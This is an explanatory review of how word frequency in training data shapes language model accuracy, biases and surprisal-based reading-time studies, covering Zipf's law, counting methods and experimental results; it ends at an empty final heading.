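# How word frequency in training data affects language models and the methods used to interpret them

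## What is word frequency, and how is it counted for a language model?

Word frequency is how often a word occurs in a body of text, or corpus. In almost any English corpus, "the" occurs many thousands of times as often as "catamaran". Psychologists have long known that people recognise common words faster than rare ones. Language models learn from text with the same imbalance, which may affect them too.

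A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token in a text, where a token is a whole word or a piece of one. Training runs through a very large corpus, the training data, and at each position adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to make the token that actually follows more probable. Most large models get their tokens from byte-pair encoding, an algorithm described step by step in *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (Berman and Stapleton, 2026). It starts with single characters, merges the most frequent adjacent pair in the corpus into a new symbol, and repeats. Common words therefore tend to become single tokens and rare words several fragments, so word frequency affects how text is split even before the model is trained.

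### Zipf's law and the long tail

If one ranks the words of a corpus from most to least frequent, the frequency *f* of the word at rank *r* falls off roughly as

$$f(r) \propto \frac{1}{r^{\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha \approx 1.$$

This is Zipf's law, named after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf. With an exponent of exactly 1, the second most common word occurs half as often as the most common one, and the thousandth most common occurs a thousandth as often.

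Under Zipf's law, most words are rare. Suppose a vocabulary has 100,000 words and the most common one occurs a million times. The 90,000 words beyond rank 10,000 would each occur at most 100 times, while the top 300 words, or 0.3% of the vocabulary, would make up about 52% of the text. Real English is similar, and *Zipfian Distributions in Child-Directed Speech* cites an estimate that 0.3% of distinct words account for half of all occurrences. The many words that make up the other half are called the long tail.

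Many words in the tail occur only once. Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, fitted three versions of the law to 31,075 English texts from Project Gutenberg. In the best-performing version, the share of distinct words occurring at least *n* times is 1/*n*^(β−1), with β usually near 2. At β = 2, half the distinct words occur at least twice and the other half only once. Even this version passed the statistical test for only about 40% of the texts, so the law is an approximation.

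Piantadosi (2014), in *Zipf's word frequency law in natural language*, calls the real distribution "near-Zipfian". A correction by the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot replaces the rank *r* with *r* + 2.7, which lowers the predicted frequency ratio between the two most common words from 2 to about 1.3, but systematic deviations remain. Piantadosi also points to a measurement problem. Researchers usually take a word's rank and frequency from the same corpus, so a word that is overrepresented by chance also gets too high a rank, and the curve looks smoother than it should. When he split a corpus in two and took rank from one half and frequency from the other, the points scattered widely at the rare end, because counts are least reliable for rare words.

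Researchers disagree about why Zipf's law holds. Berman (2025), in *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models*, derives a Zipf-like curve, with a tail of strings that mostly occur once, from independent draws of letters and spaces alone. Tokens follow the pattern too, so splitting words into pieces does not remove the imbalance in frequency. Berman and Stapleton found that token frequencies move closer to Zipf's law as byte-pair merges accumulate, and *Pre-trained Models Perform the Best When Token Distributions Follow Zipf's Law* (2025) reports the same shift when the tokenizer's vocabulary grows.

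### The Zipf scale

Raw counts depend on the size of the corpus, so researchers need a common scale. The one that most of the work on language models uses comes from psychology. *SUBTLEX-UK* (2014), a frequency database built from about 201 million words of BBC subtitles, introduced the Zipf scale:

$$\text{Zipf value} = \log_{10}(\text{occurrences per billion words}).$$

Each point on the scale is a tenfold difference in frequency. Researchers used to report frequency as occurrences per million words, which misled people. An influential early word list was based on a corpus of only one million words, so one per million came to seem like the lowest possible frequency. About 80% of the distinct words in SUBTLEX-UK are rarer than that.

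The table converts a few values. Two of them, 4.05 and 1.85, are the median frequencies of the most common and rarest bands of words in the test of language models' grammatical knowledge introduced in *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026).

| Zipf value | About one occurrence per | In 201 million words of subtitles | In a trillion words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,000 words | 201,000 | 1 billion |
| 4.05 | 89,000 words | 2,260 | 11 million |
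| 3 | 1 million words | 201 | 1 million |
| 1.85 | 14 million words | 14 | 71,000 |
| 1 | 100 million words | 2 | 10,000 |

Whether a word counts as rare depends on the size of the corpus. A word at Zipf 1.85 would appear about 14 times in three years of subtitles from nine BBC channels. At the same rate, it would appear about 71,000 times in a trillion words of training data. Training corpora are usually measured in tokens, which outnumber words, so the count for a trillion tokens would be somewhat lower. A model that does poorly on such a word may therefore still have had many examples to learn from.

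A word that never occurs in a corpus has no Zipf value, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The usual remedy is to add one to every count. Under the SUBTLEX-UK formula, an unseen word then gets a value of about 0.70 in the full corpus, but 2.23 in the much smaller subcorpus of programmes for preschool children. The second value is higher because the subcorpus contains so little text, but a reader could mistake it for evidence that the word is fairly well attested.

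### What the studies count

Two papers can both report "frequency effects" and have counted different things.

Even a simple word count requires decisions about what to count as a word. Nearly a quarter of the distinct words in the first pass over the BBC subtitles contained a hyphen, and the compilers split them because the resulting counts predicted people's reaction times better. Spelling variants can also be counted separately. In an early version of wordfreq, a free Python library of word frequencies, "cafe" had a frequency of 12.9 per million in English and "café" 3.4, a difference of more than half a Zipf point. White and Arase count inflected forms such as "walks" and "walked" separately, while another study might pool them under "walk".

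Token counts measure frequency in the units the model processes. A rare word may consist of very common tokens, so it can have a low word count but high token counts. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) therefore measures word and token frequency separately, along with the frequency of single letters. Models also differ in how they split text into tokens. The Pile, a public corpus of English text, has 334 billion tokens under one tokenizer, while a filtered part of it has 360 billion under another. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compares models with different tokenizers, so it counts everything in whole words.

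An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words or tokens, and its count is the number of times that exact run occurs. In a simple language model built from these counts, the probability of a word after a given context is the count of the context followed by that word, divided by the count of the context alone. When *n* = 1, there is no context, and the probability is the word's relative frequency.

Storing every n-gram in advance is impractical at this scale. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) estimate that a table of five-word runs in a 1.4-trillion-token corpus would take 28 terabytes. Their system instead sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, which places all occurrences of a phrase next to one another. It then calculates the count from where the first and last occurrences fall in the sorted list. A query on that corpus takes less than 20 milliseconds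 on average, and the indexes they built cover 5 trillion tokens of open text.

Studies of factual knowledge need counts of entities, which are the people, places and things that facts are about. For *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) searched about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 names and terms. They also counted co-occurrences, cases where two terms such as "John Lennon" and "The Beatles" appear in the same stretch of text. A co-occurrence count is an imperfect proxy for how often the text states the fact that links the two terms, since a passage can mention both without saying how they are related.

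A document count is the number of separate texts that contain a word, however often the word appears in each. This is useful because, as SUBTLEX-UK explains, a word that occurs 100 times in one or two television episodes, perhaps as a character's surname, is less familiar than one that occurs 100 times across 80 broadcasts. In earlier work on American subtitles, document counts explained up to 4% more of the variation in reaction times than raw counts did, though part of that advantage came from the shape of the statistical model.

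### Counting the real corpus, or a stand-in for it

The best measure of word frequency for a language model is the count in its own training text, which researchers can get only for open models. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released *Pythia*, a family of models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each with 154 versions saved during training. All the models were trained on the Pile in the same known order, so a researcher can work out how often a word had occurred by the time each version was saved. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, offers much the same with the Dolma corpus.

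The standard Pythia models stopped after about 300 billion of the Pile's 334 billion tokens, so a search of the whole Pile overstates what they saw by about 11%. The versions trained on a deduplicated Pile went through its 207 billion tokens roughly one and a half times, so a search of the deduplicated text understates their exposure. Co-occurrence counts can also be too high, because training cuts long documents into sequences of fixed length and two names from one document may land in different sequences. Merullo and colleagues compared whole-document counts with exact counts from OLMo's training sequences and found the whole-document counts only slightly too high. Errors of this size hardly matter on a logarithmic scale, where 11% is about a twentieth of a Zipf point.

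The training data for most commercial models is not public, so researchers estimate frequencies from other text. The study of letter counting used public word counts from a trillion-word dataset. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) estimated token frequencies from a large public corpus, adding one to each count so that no token had a frequency of zero. White and Arase used wordfreq, whose sources include Wikipedia, news, books, social media and web text.

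A general word list can be a poor proxy for word counts in a model's training data. If a model was trained heavily on program code or medical papers, some words will be far more common in its data than the list suggests. Lists also omit rare words. The larger of wordfreq's lists, at least in an early version, stopped at one occurrence per 100 million words (Zipf 1), but a word at that frequency still occurs 10,000 times in a trillion words. Lists can also be out of date, and wordfreq covers usage only up to 2021. Research Live's *Language research project ceases as generative AI has 'polluted the data'* reported that wordfreq's creator, Robyn Speer, stopped updating it because generative AI had "polluted the data". Her example was "delve", which ChatGPT uses far more than people do. Newer training corpora that include recent web text will contain the word more often than the list implies.

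*The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (Momen and Zarrieß, 2026) used both exact counts from Pythia's training data and estimates from wordfreq for the same 15,155 metaphorically used words. The exact counts correlated slightly better with the models' predictions, with a rank correlation of up to 0.61 across model sizes, compared with 0.57 for wordfreq. The difference did not change any of the paper's conclusions.

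That is reassuring for ordinary vocabulary, but less so for very rare words, technical terms and names, where a general list is weakest. Noise in a proxy usually makes a frequency effect look smaller than it is, so finding no effect with an outside word list is weaker evidence than finding none with true counts. SUBTLEX-UK warns that in psychology, a poor frequency measure can lead researchers to attribute frequency effects to other properties of words, such as their length.

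### Surprisal, attribution and the question

To relate frequency to what a model does, researchers need a measure of the model's expectations. The standard one is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a word in its context:

$$\text{surprisal}(w_i) = -\log p(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1}).$$

With natural logarithms, a word with probability one half has a surprisal of 0.69, and a word with probability one in a thousand has a surprisal of 6.9. If the tokenizer splits a word, the word's surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals. Two tokens with probabilities 0.1 and 0.5 give the word a probability of 0.05 and a surprisal of 2.3 + 0.7 = 3.0.

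A word's surprisal depends on its context as well as its frequency. If a model ignored context, a word's surprisal would be the negative logarithm of its relative frequency. With context, a good model will give the rare word "Ouagadougou" a probability close to 1 after "The capital of Burkina Faso is". "Because" is a common word, but it would have very high surprisal after "She drank the".

Surprisal describes the output, but it does not show which parts of the input led to it. An attribution score, or saliency score, is a number that some method gives to each word of the input to express how much that word contributed to the model's output. If a model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", a method might mark up the sentence as follows, in invented figures:

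> The (0.02) capital (0.31) of (0.04) **France (0.58)** is (0.05)

Replacing "France" with "Tuvalu" keeps the form of the sentence and the kind of fact requested, but the country's name is far rarer. If the score for "Tuvalu" is higher or lower than 0.58, the model may have relied on the rarer name to a different degree, or the method may respond to rarity whether or not the model does. If frequency changes what a model does, does it also change the explanations people draw from these methods, and if so, are those explanations still right?

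## Do models do better on words and facts they have seen more often?

Models do better on words and facts they have seen more often in most tasks that researchers have tested, sometimes by a wide margin. The strongest evidence is about facts. When researchers removed documents from a training corpus and retrained a model, its accuracy fell on questions related to those documents. For arithmetic, logical inference and the wording of prompts, the evidence is mostly correlational. In at least one task, counting the letters in a word, word frequency makes almost no difference.

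### Arithmetic with common and rare numbers

Multiplication follows the same rule whatever the numbers, so a model that had learned the rule should do about as well on 23 × 18 as on 24 × 18. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, using GPT-J-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile. They counted how often each number occurs in the Pile, then gave the model pairs of numbers to add or multiply, one below 100 and the other from 1 to 50. Most prompts began with 2 to 16 solved examples.

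They summarised the effect of frequency as a performance gap, the difference in average accuracy between the most and least frequent tenths of the numbers:

$$\Delta = \text{Acc}(\text{most frequent } 10\%) - \text{Acc}(\text{least frequent } 10\%).$$

| Task | Solved examples in prompt | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9 | 77.6 |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2 | 16.8 |
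| Addition, with "#" in place of "plus" | 16 | 26.2 | 38.5 |
| Converting years to months | 16 | 56.7 | 58.7 |
| Converting decades to years | 8 | 99.6 | 0.0 |

A gap of 77.6 points means the model got at least 77.6% of multiplications right with the most common numbers and at most 22.4% right with the rarest. In the "#" task, the model had to work out from the solved examples that the symbol meant addition. Going from 2 examples to 16 raised its overall accuracy from 7.8% to 26.2%, but the gap grew from 18.1 to 38.5 points because accuracy rose more with common numbers than with rare ones. For the time conversions, the researchers counted how often the number and the unit occur within five words of each other.

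Even the "rare" numbers in this experiment occur in the Pile on the order of millions of times, yet the model's accuracy still varied with how often a number appeared.

The exception is converting decades to years, where the gap vanished. Razeghi and colleagues suggest that the model can generalise on this task because it only requires adding a zero. They also acknowledge that they may have counted the wrong thing for this task. Either way, the model got nearly every answer right, which leaves little room for a large gap.

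Razeghi and colleagues do not claim that frequency causes higher accuracy. Some common numbers, such as 10, 20 and 50, are also round and easy to multiply, so part of the gap may exist because those problems are easier. That does not obviously explain why accuracy differed by more than 20 points between problems with 24 and problems with 23, since neither number is round.

### Facts and the documents that support them

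Facts, unlike the answers to arithmetic problems, can't be derived from a rule. A model can only know where Dante was born if its training text contained the information in some form. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) asked how many times the information needs to appear in the training text.

For each question, they counted the training documents that mention both the question's main entity and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", those are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They searched 2.1 terabytes of text with entity-linking software, which matches names in text to entries in a database. The researchers call the documents they found relevant, but only 33% of a sample of 300 that they read contained enough to answer the question. Another 27% contained some useful information, and the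 remaining 40% contained none.

Even with this much noise in the counts, accuracy rose steeply as the counts increased. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM-176B correctly answered about 25% of questions with around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000. The trend also held for the GPT-Neo family of models and on a second set of questions, Natural Questions.

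An average score can hide poor performance on rare facts. Most TriviaQA questions are about facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents in the Pile, so a model's overall score is a poor measure of how it does on more obscure ones. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) makes the same criticism of current evaluation practice in general.

Common entities seem to help mainly because they appear alongside more other entities. Across all the questions, accuracy also correlates with the number of documents that mention one entity, such as Dante, with or without the other, such as Florence. But when Kandpal and colleagues looked only at questions whose two entities appear together in fewer than five documents, the count for either entity alone no longer correlated with accuracy.

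Questions about obscure things do not appear to be harder in themselves. On Natural Questions, human annotators were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The annotators had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, though, while the models answered from memory. With the right Wikipedia passage in the prompt, GPT-Neo models also did better on questions with fewer relevant documents, so their weakness was in recalling facts about obscure people and places, not in reading about them.

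#### The retraining test

To test for cause, Kandpal and colleagues first trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte corpus of web text. They then took 100 TriviaQA questions from each tenfold range of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on what was left.

Both models did badly on questions that had few relevant documents to begin with, so the deletions made little difference there. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had many, as one would expect if the knowledge came from the documents.

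One weakness of the test is that the second model was slightly worse overall, because deleting about 30% of C4 meant training it for 30% fewer steps. The researchers dealt with this by comparing the models only on questions whose documents they had deleted, but the general decline affects those questions too. They could have measured its effect by also comparing the models on equally well-documented questions whose documents stayed in the corpus. Since the general decline was slight and the drop on well-documented questions was large, the missing documents are still the most likely explanation.

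The experiment also removed all the relevant documents for a question at once. It therefore shows that accuracy depends on those documents, but not how much accuracy would rise if a fact had 1,000 relevant documents instead of 100.

### When the effect appears in training

Both studies mostly looked at finished models. Biderman and colleagues used saved versions of Pythia to follow the correlation as it developed during training. They repeated the arithmetic and TriviaQA tests on models of different sizes and compared each saved version's accuracy with how many times the relevant terms had appeared in its training data up to that point.

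In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, the correlation appeared only after about 65,000 training steps (45% of the way through training, or about 136 billion tokens). Smaller models mostly did not show it. For multiplication, the gap between the most and least frequent tenths of the numbers then widened as training went on.

Biderman and colleagues describe the correlation between frequency and accuracy as an emergent property of larger models, but the smaller models got too few answers right to show a large accuracy gap between common and rare items. Models with fewer than a billion parameters could not do the tasks even with 16 solved examples. Razeghi and colleagues found something similar in the smaller GPT-Neo models, which had smaller gaps than GPT-J-6B but got their few correct answers mainly on common numbers. The gap is therefore likely to be largest at intermediate accuracy,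 and comparing it across models can mislead if their accuracy differs a lot.

### Inference that favours the more common word

Most studies of the long tail have tested memory for facts, but *CoLoTa* (2025) tests commonsense reasoning about obscure entities. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) found in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* that frequency can also affect inferences between ordinary words.

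Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one statement (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). Cheng and colleagues used wordfreq to compare the frequency of the verbs in the two statements. In Levy/Holt, the benchmark they tested on, the hypothesis's verbs were on average about 2.4 times as frequent as the premise's when the hypothesis followed, and somewhat less frequent when it did not. Two other datasets, RTE and MNLI, showed the same pattern more weakly, with the hypothesis's verbs only 2% to 5% more frequent when it followed.

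This pattern makes sense because valid inferences often go from a specific word to a more general one, and general words tend to be more common. For example, if someone whispered to a friend, they talked to the friend. In WordNet, a database of word meanings, the more general verb in such pairs is on average about three times as frequent as the more specific one. A model can therefore get many answers right by guessing that a statement follows if its verb is the more common one.

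To test whether models do this, Cheng and colleagues split Levy/Holt into items that follow the frequency pattern and items that go against it. The table shows an example of each.

| | Agrees with the pattern | Goes against the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis follows | X whispered to Y, so X talked to Y | X bought Y, so X purchased Y |
| Hypothesis does not follow | X talked to Y, so X whispered to Y | X sued Y, so X paid Y |

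All the models did worse on items that go against the pattern. The next table gives their scores before and after fine-tuning (further training) on Entailment Graphs, a collection of inference examples. The score is the area under the curve, or AUC, where 100 is perfect.

| Model | Agrees, before | Against, before | Agrees, after | Against, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 57.2 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
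| Llama-3-8B | 74.0 | 61.7 | 85.2 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 73.5 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 84.3 | 70.6 | 85.3 | 69.7 |

The scores before fine-tuning are suggestive, but items that go against the frequency pattern often also go against the usual direction from specific to general, and they may simply be harder. Cheng and colleagues give no human scores that would settle this.

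The effect of fine-tuning is stronger evidence. In the Entailment Graphs data, when the premise entails the hypothesis, the hypothesis's verbs are nearly six times as frequent as the premise's. Training on this data raised Mistral-7B's score by 18 points on items that fit this pattern and by less than 2 points on the others. Two of the four models got slightly worse on items that go against the pattern. If the models had mainly learned to reason better, we would expect some improvement on those items too.

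This effect differs from the one in trivia questions, where a model does worse when it has seen too little about something. In this case the words may all be familiar, and the model makes mistakes because it uses their relative frequency as a clue to whether a statement is true.

### The same prompt in more common words

If models do better with common words, rewriting prompts to use them might help. *Adam's Law* (Lu, Z.L. and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general rule, the Textual Frequency Law, that when several prompts have the same meaning, people should use the one with the highest textual frequency. It recommends the same for fine-tuning text.

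They define the textual frequency of a sentence *x* with *K* words as the geometric mean of the frequencies of its words:

$$\text{sfreq}(x) = \left(\prod_{k=1}^{K} \text{wfreq}(x_k)\right)^{1/K}.$$

The logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms, so this amounts to ranking sentences by the average Zipf value of their words. A sentence of four words with Zipf values of 6, 6, 5 and 3 has an average of 5. Replacing the last word with one at Zipf 5 raises the average to 5.5, which makes the sentence's textual frequency about three times as high. Despite its name, textual frequency depends only on how common the individual words are, not on their order or on how often the sentence or any phrase in it occurs.

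To test the rule, Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write 20 versions of each of 1,319 maths word problems, ten in more common words and ten in less common ones. For each problem, they picked the versions with the highest and lowest textual frequency. They kept only the 738 problems for which three annotators agreed that both versions meant the same as the original.

The common wording raised accuracy by about 8 points for all three models reported in detail: from 63.6% to 71.5% for DeepSeek-V3, from 60.7% to 68.7% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 80.5% to 88.8% for Llama-3.3-70B. On commonsense questions, the gain was only about 2 points. When DeepSeek-V3 translated from English into 100 languages, the common wording raised its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, for 99 of them. For over a third of those 99, the gain was less than a point.

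These results show that wording matters, but it is less clear whether frequency is the reason. The instructions asked GPT-4o-mini for "less common, more complex words" in one set and "more common, simpler words" in the other, so the two sets differ in complexity as well as frequency. By a standard readability formula, the rare versions of the maths problems were two school grades harder. In the translation set, the rare versions were also three words longer on average.

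Lu and colleagues respond that complexity correlates only weakly with frequency in their data. In 144 pairs of translation sentences with equally deep grammatical structure, the common wording still scored 4.8 BLEU points higher. Sentence structure is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but other explanations remain possible. Rewrites with unusual words can sound unnatural or shift the meaning slightly, even if annotators accept them. The common versions may also be closer to the original problems, which could have been in the models' training data. Comparing both versions with the original wording would show whether common words improve performance or strange rewrites reduce it.

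Two details of the results also call for caution. The paper reports that whenever a model solved the rare version of a maths problem, it also solved the common one. This would be unusual, since one would expect at least a few problems to go the other way by chance. *TOKDRIFT* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) changed only the spacing or naming style in program code, and a 32-billion-parameter model still switched between right and wrong answers about 6% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 also scored 17 points below the much smaller Llama-3.3-70B, which may mean that something about the prompts or the scoring affected the results.

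The recommendation for fine-tuning has less support. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to translate from English into four languages. Training on common wordings gave higher BLEU scores than training on rare ones for Kabuverdianu and Latvian, but lower scores for Kikuyu and Pangasinan. Training on common wordings gave higher scores in all four languages only when the researchers also sorted the training examples from lowest to highest frequency.

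### Reward models and common words

Frequency can also affect how models judge text. A reward model scores possible answers to a prompt by how much people are predicted to prefer them. Developers use these scores to train chatbots, so a reward model's preference for common words could spread to the chatbots.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, tested ten open reward models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary (about 128,000 or 256,000, depending on the model) as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They repeated this with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest". They then tested whether words that are more frequent in general English got higher scores, first without and then with a control for sentiment (how positive or negative a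 word is).

| Prompt | Models with a significant positive slope | After controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| "best" | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| "greatest" | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| "worst" | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Controlling for sentiment matters because positive words are both more common in English and better answers to a question about the best thing ever. For "best", the control removed the effect in eight of the ten models, though some of the drop could be due to smaller samples if the sentiment ratings covered fewer words. The "worst" result is the most convincing of the three because positive words are bad answers to that question, so sentiment cannot explain why common words scored higher.

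Christian and colleagues compare this to the "mere-exposure effect" in psychology, in which people come to like things they have seen more often. They suggest that the preference carries over from the language models on which developers build reward models. It may also arise partly because common words are often more sensible answers to a simple question than obscure words or fragments of code. The preference is far from absolute. One model's two highest-scoring answers to the "greatest" prompt were "LOVE" and "felicity", and it also gave a very high score to "sonder", a word coined in 2012.

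### Letter counting, where frequency matters little

Many language models have trouble counting letters, such as the number of times "r" occurs in "strawberry". *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* tested eight models on 10,000 words and found that they did no better on words they had seen more often.

Most of the models made a mistake on more than half of the words, and the best, GPT-4o, did so on 17%. Errors had effectively no rank correlation with word frequency (−0.05 to 0.02). Words with more common tokens had very slightly fewer errors, with a rank correlation of −0.08 to −0.15 between errors and the average frequency of a word's tokens.

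The models struggled mainly with repeated letters. The number of repeats in a word correlated with errors at between 0.45 and 0.72. The models also made more errors on letters that are more common in English, the opposite of the expected frequency effect. This may be because common letters are more likely to repeat within a word.

The strong correlation for repeated letters shows that the experiment could detect a reasonably large effect. Noise could still hide a weak one, since the word counts came from a stand-in corpus. The researchers also chose the words at random from a list of a third of a million. Most distinct words are rare, so very few of the chosen words would have been among the most common in English. The result is therefore good evidence that frequency matters little among less common words, but weaker evidence about the most common ones.

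Letter counting probably differs from trivia questions because seeing a word many times in ordinary text does little to teach a model how it is spelled. Documents that mention Dante and Florence often state that he was born there, but few documents about strawberries give the number of times the letter "r" occurs in the word. Frequency should help most when each extra occurrence gives the model more of the information the task requires.

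### Does scale or reasoning training remove the effect?

Larger models answer questions about rare facts more accurately. Kandpal and colleagues found that, on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy in the BLOOM family rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters. The slope was so shallow that, extending the line, they estimated a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match human accuracy on these questions. Elsewhere in the paper, they estimate 10^15 parameters for competitive accuracy on long-tail questions.

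The thousandfold difference between these numbers is a reason not to take either literally. The higher estimate extends the line almost seven orders of magnitude beyond the largest BLOOM model, which has about 1.8 × 10^11 parameters. It also assumes only size changes, whereas newer models differ from BLOOM in their training data and methods too.

More training text may help less than expected, because different corpora tend to lack the same facts. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to each TriviaQA question in five corpora, and the rank correlations between corpora ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. Retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant text and adds it to the prompt, worked better. With three paragraphs from Wikipedia, GPT-Neo models no longer did badly on questions about rare facts. Some dependence on frequency remained, because the search program was slightly better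 at finding text on well-documented facts.

The other effects also persisted in larger models. In the inference study, Llama-3-70B scored higher than Llama-3-8B on both kinds of items, but the gap between them was 13.7 points for the larger model and 12.3 for the smaller. In *Adam's Law*, common wording in maths problems helped Llama-3.3-70B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 about as much as it helped GPT-4o-mini.

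In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues argued that training a model to predict text leaves it better at tasks whose answers are probable text, even when probability should be irrelevant, as in decoding a simple cipher. The probability of text depends partly on word frequency. In a 2024 follow-up, they found that OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason through a problem at length before answering, did much better than earlier models but was still more accurate when the text was more probable.

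Cheng and colleagues' inference study included one model with a form of reasoning training, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger reasoning model, R1. It scored 8.5 points lower on items that go against the frequency pattern than on items that agree with it. That gap is smaller than the 12.3 points for Llama-3-8B, but about the same as the 8.1 points for Mistral-7B, which had no such training. After fine-tuning on the Entailment Graphs data, the gap grew to 18.6 points, so reasoning training did not prevent the model from learning the frequency shortcut.

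We cannot tell from one small model whether frequency has the same effect in the much stronger reasoning models of 2026. Testing them will also require harder questions, because a model that gets almost every answer right can show no frequency gap. This happened when GPT-J-6B converted decades to years, and it could happen when a strong model does two-digit multiplication, even if frequency still affects it on harder problems.

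## How does frequency affect the match between model predictions and human reading?

Larger models predict rare words more accurately, which helps with most tasks but causes a problem for researchers who use them to study how people read. In most English studies since about 2022, surprisal from larger models has matched human reading times worse than surprisal from smaller ones, and the mismatch grows most on rare words.

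### Why researchers compare surprisal with reading times

People read a word faster when they can predict it. For example, after "The boy will eat the", the word "cake" takes less effort to read than "ball". Surprisal theory, which comes from work by John Hale in 2001 and Roger Levy in 2008, holds that the effort a word requires rises with its surprisal.

To test this, researchers need to know how predictable each word is. The traditional method is the cloze task, in which people complete an unfinished sentence and researchers count how many give each word. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) points out that this works badly for improbable words. Few people would complete "I purchased a" with either "banana" or "cassowary", so reliably estimating the difference between two such words could take many millions of participants, whereas a language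 model gives a probability for both.

Researchers measure reading times in two main ways. In self-paced reading, participants press a key to reveal each word, and the time between presses is the reading time. In eye tracking, a device records how long the eyes rest on each word. Researchers then fit a regression that predicts these times from simple word properties, such as length and frequency, and check how much adding surprisal improves the predictions.

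In early studies, models that predicted text better also matched human reading times better. According to Oh and Linzen, this relationship reversed in studies from around 2022 on, which used much larger models. More training can also worsen the match. In 2023, Oh and Schuler found that surprisal from the Pythia models fitted reading times best after about 2 billion training tokens, less than 1% of the way through training.

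### The mismatch is largest on rare words

In *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size...*, Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024) used four collections of English reading times to test whether rare words were responsible.

| Corpus | Readers | Text | Words | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Stories | 181 | 10 stories | 10,245 | Self-paced reading |
| Dundee | 10 | 67 newspaper editorials | 51,501 | Eye tracking |
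| GECO | 14 | An Agatha Christie novel | 56,441 | Eye tracking |
| Provo | 84 | 55 short passages | 2,746 | Eye tracking |

They calculated surprisal with 25 models from four families (GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and Pythia). Eight of them were Pythia models, and the largest, from the OPT family, had 66 billion parameters. For each model, they fitted a regression of roughly this form:

$$\log(\text{reading time}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{surprisal} + \beta_2\,\text{length} + \beta_3\,(-\log\text{frequency}) + \dots + \text{error}$$

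They then divided the words of each corpus into fifths by their frequency in about 33 billion tokens of the Pile and compared the size of the errors across the fifths.

Errors in predicted reading time generally grew with model size on all four corpora, most steeply for the rarest fifth of words. Large and small models also differed most in the surprisal they assigned to these words. People usually read rare words more slowly, but the large models assigned many of them fairly low surprisal, so the regression predicted reading times that were too short.

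On common words, larger models did worse mainly because the regression overestimated reading times by more. Oh and colleagues think this is mostly a side effect of larger models' lower surprisal overall, which leads the regression to assign more reading time to each unit of surprisal. Large and small models give common words similar surprisal, so the higher rate makes the predicted times for those words too long.

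The regression already included word frequency, but this was not enough to correct the errors on rare words. A frequency term adds the same amount for any two equally rare words, even when the model gives both a high probability and readers expect only one of them.

Saved versions of the Pythia models show that the mismatch arises after about 1,000 training steps (2 billion tokens). Until then, models of all sizes gave similar surprisal, and learning to predict rarer words improved the match with reading times. From step 2,000, the larger models kept getting better at predicting rare words while the smaller ones slowed down. The errors in predicting reading times for rare words then grew, and they grew faster for the larger models. This explains why the match peaks at 2 billion tokens and why it depends on model size.

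### Cutting the context

Large models might predict rare words better because they make more use of text from much earlier in the passage. An unusual surname, for instance, is easier to predict if it has already appeared. To test this explanation, Oh and colleagues recalculated surprisal for the rarest fifth of words while giving the Pythia models only the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens of context. This is a simple form of occlusion, an attribution method that removes part of the input and measures how much the output changes.

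Surprisal rose for every model as the context got shorter, and it rose more for larger models. The larger models had therefore benefited more from the distant text. But even with only nine tokens of context, they predicted the rare words better than smaller models did, so they must also have learned stronger associations between nearby words.

The test did not include common words, so it cannot show whether rare words depend on distant context more than common words do. It also measured only the change in surprisal, not whether the shorter context improved the match with reading times. An earlier study by Kuribayashi and colleagues had found that shortening the context improves this match.

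### Do large models know too much?

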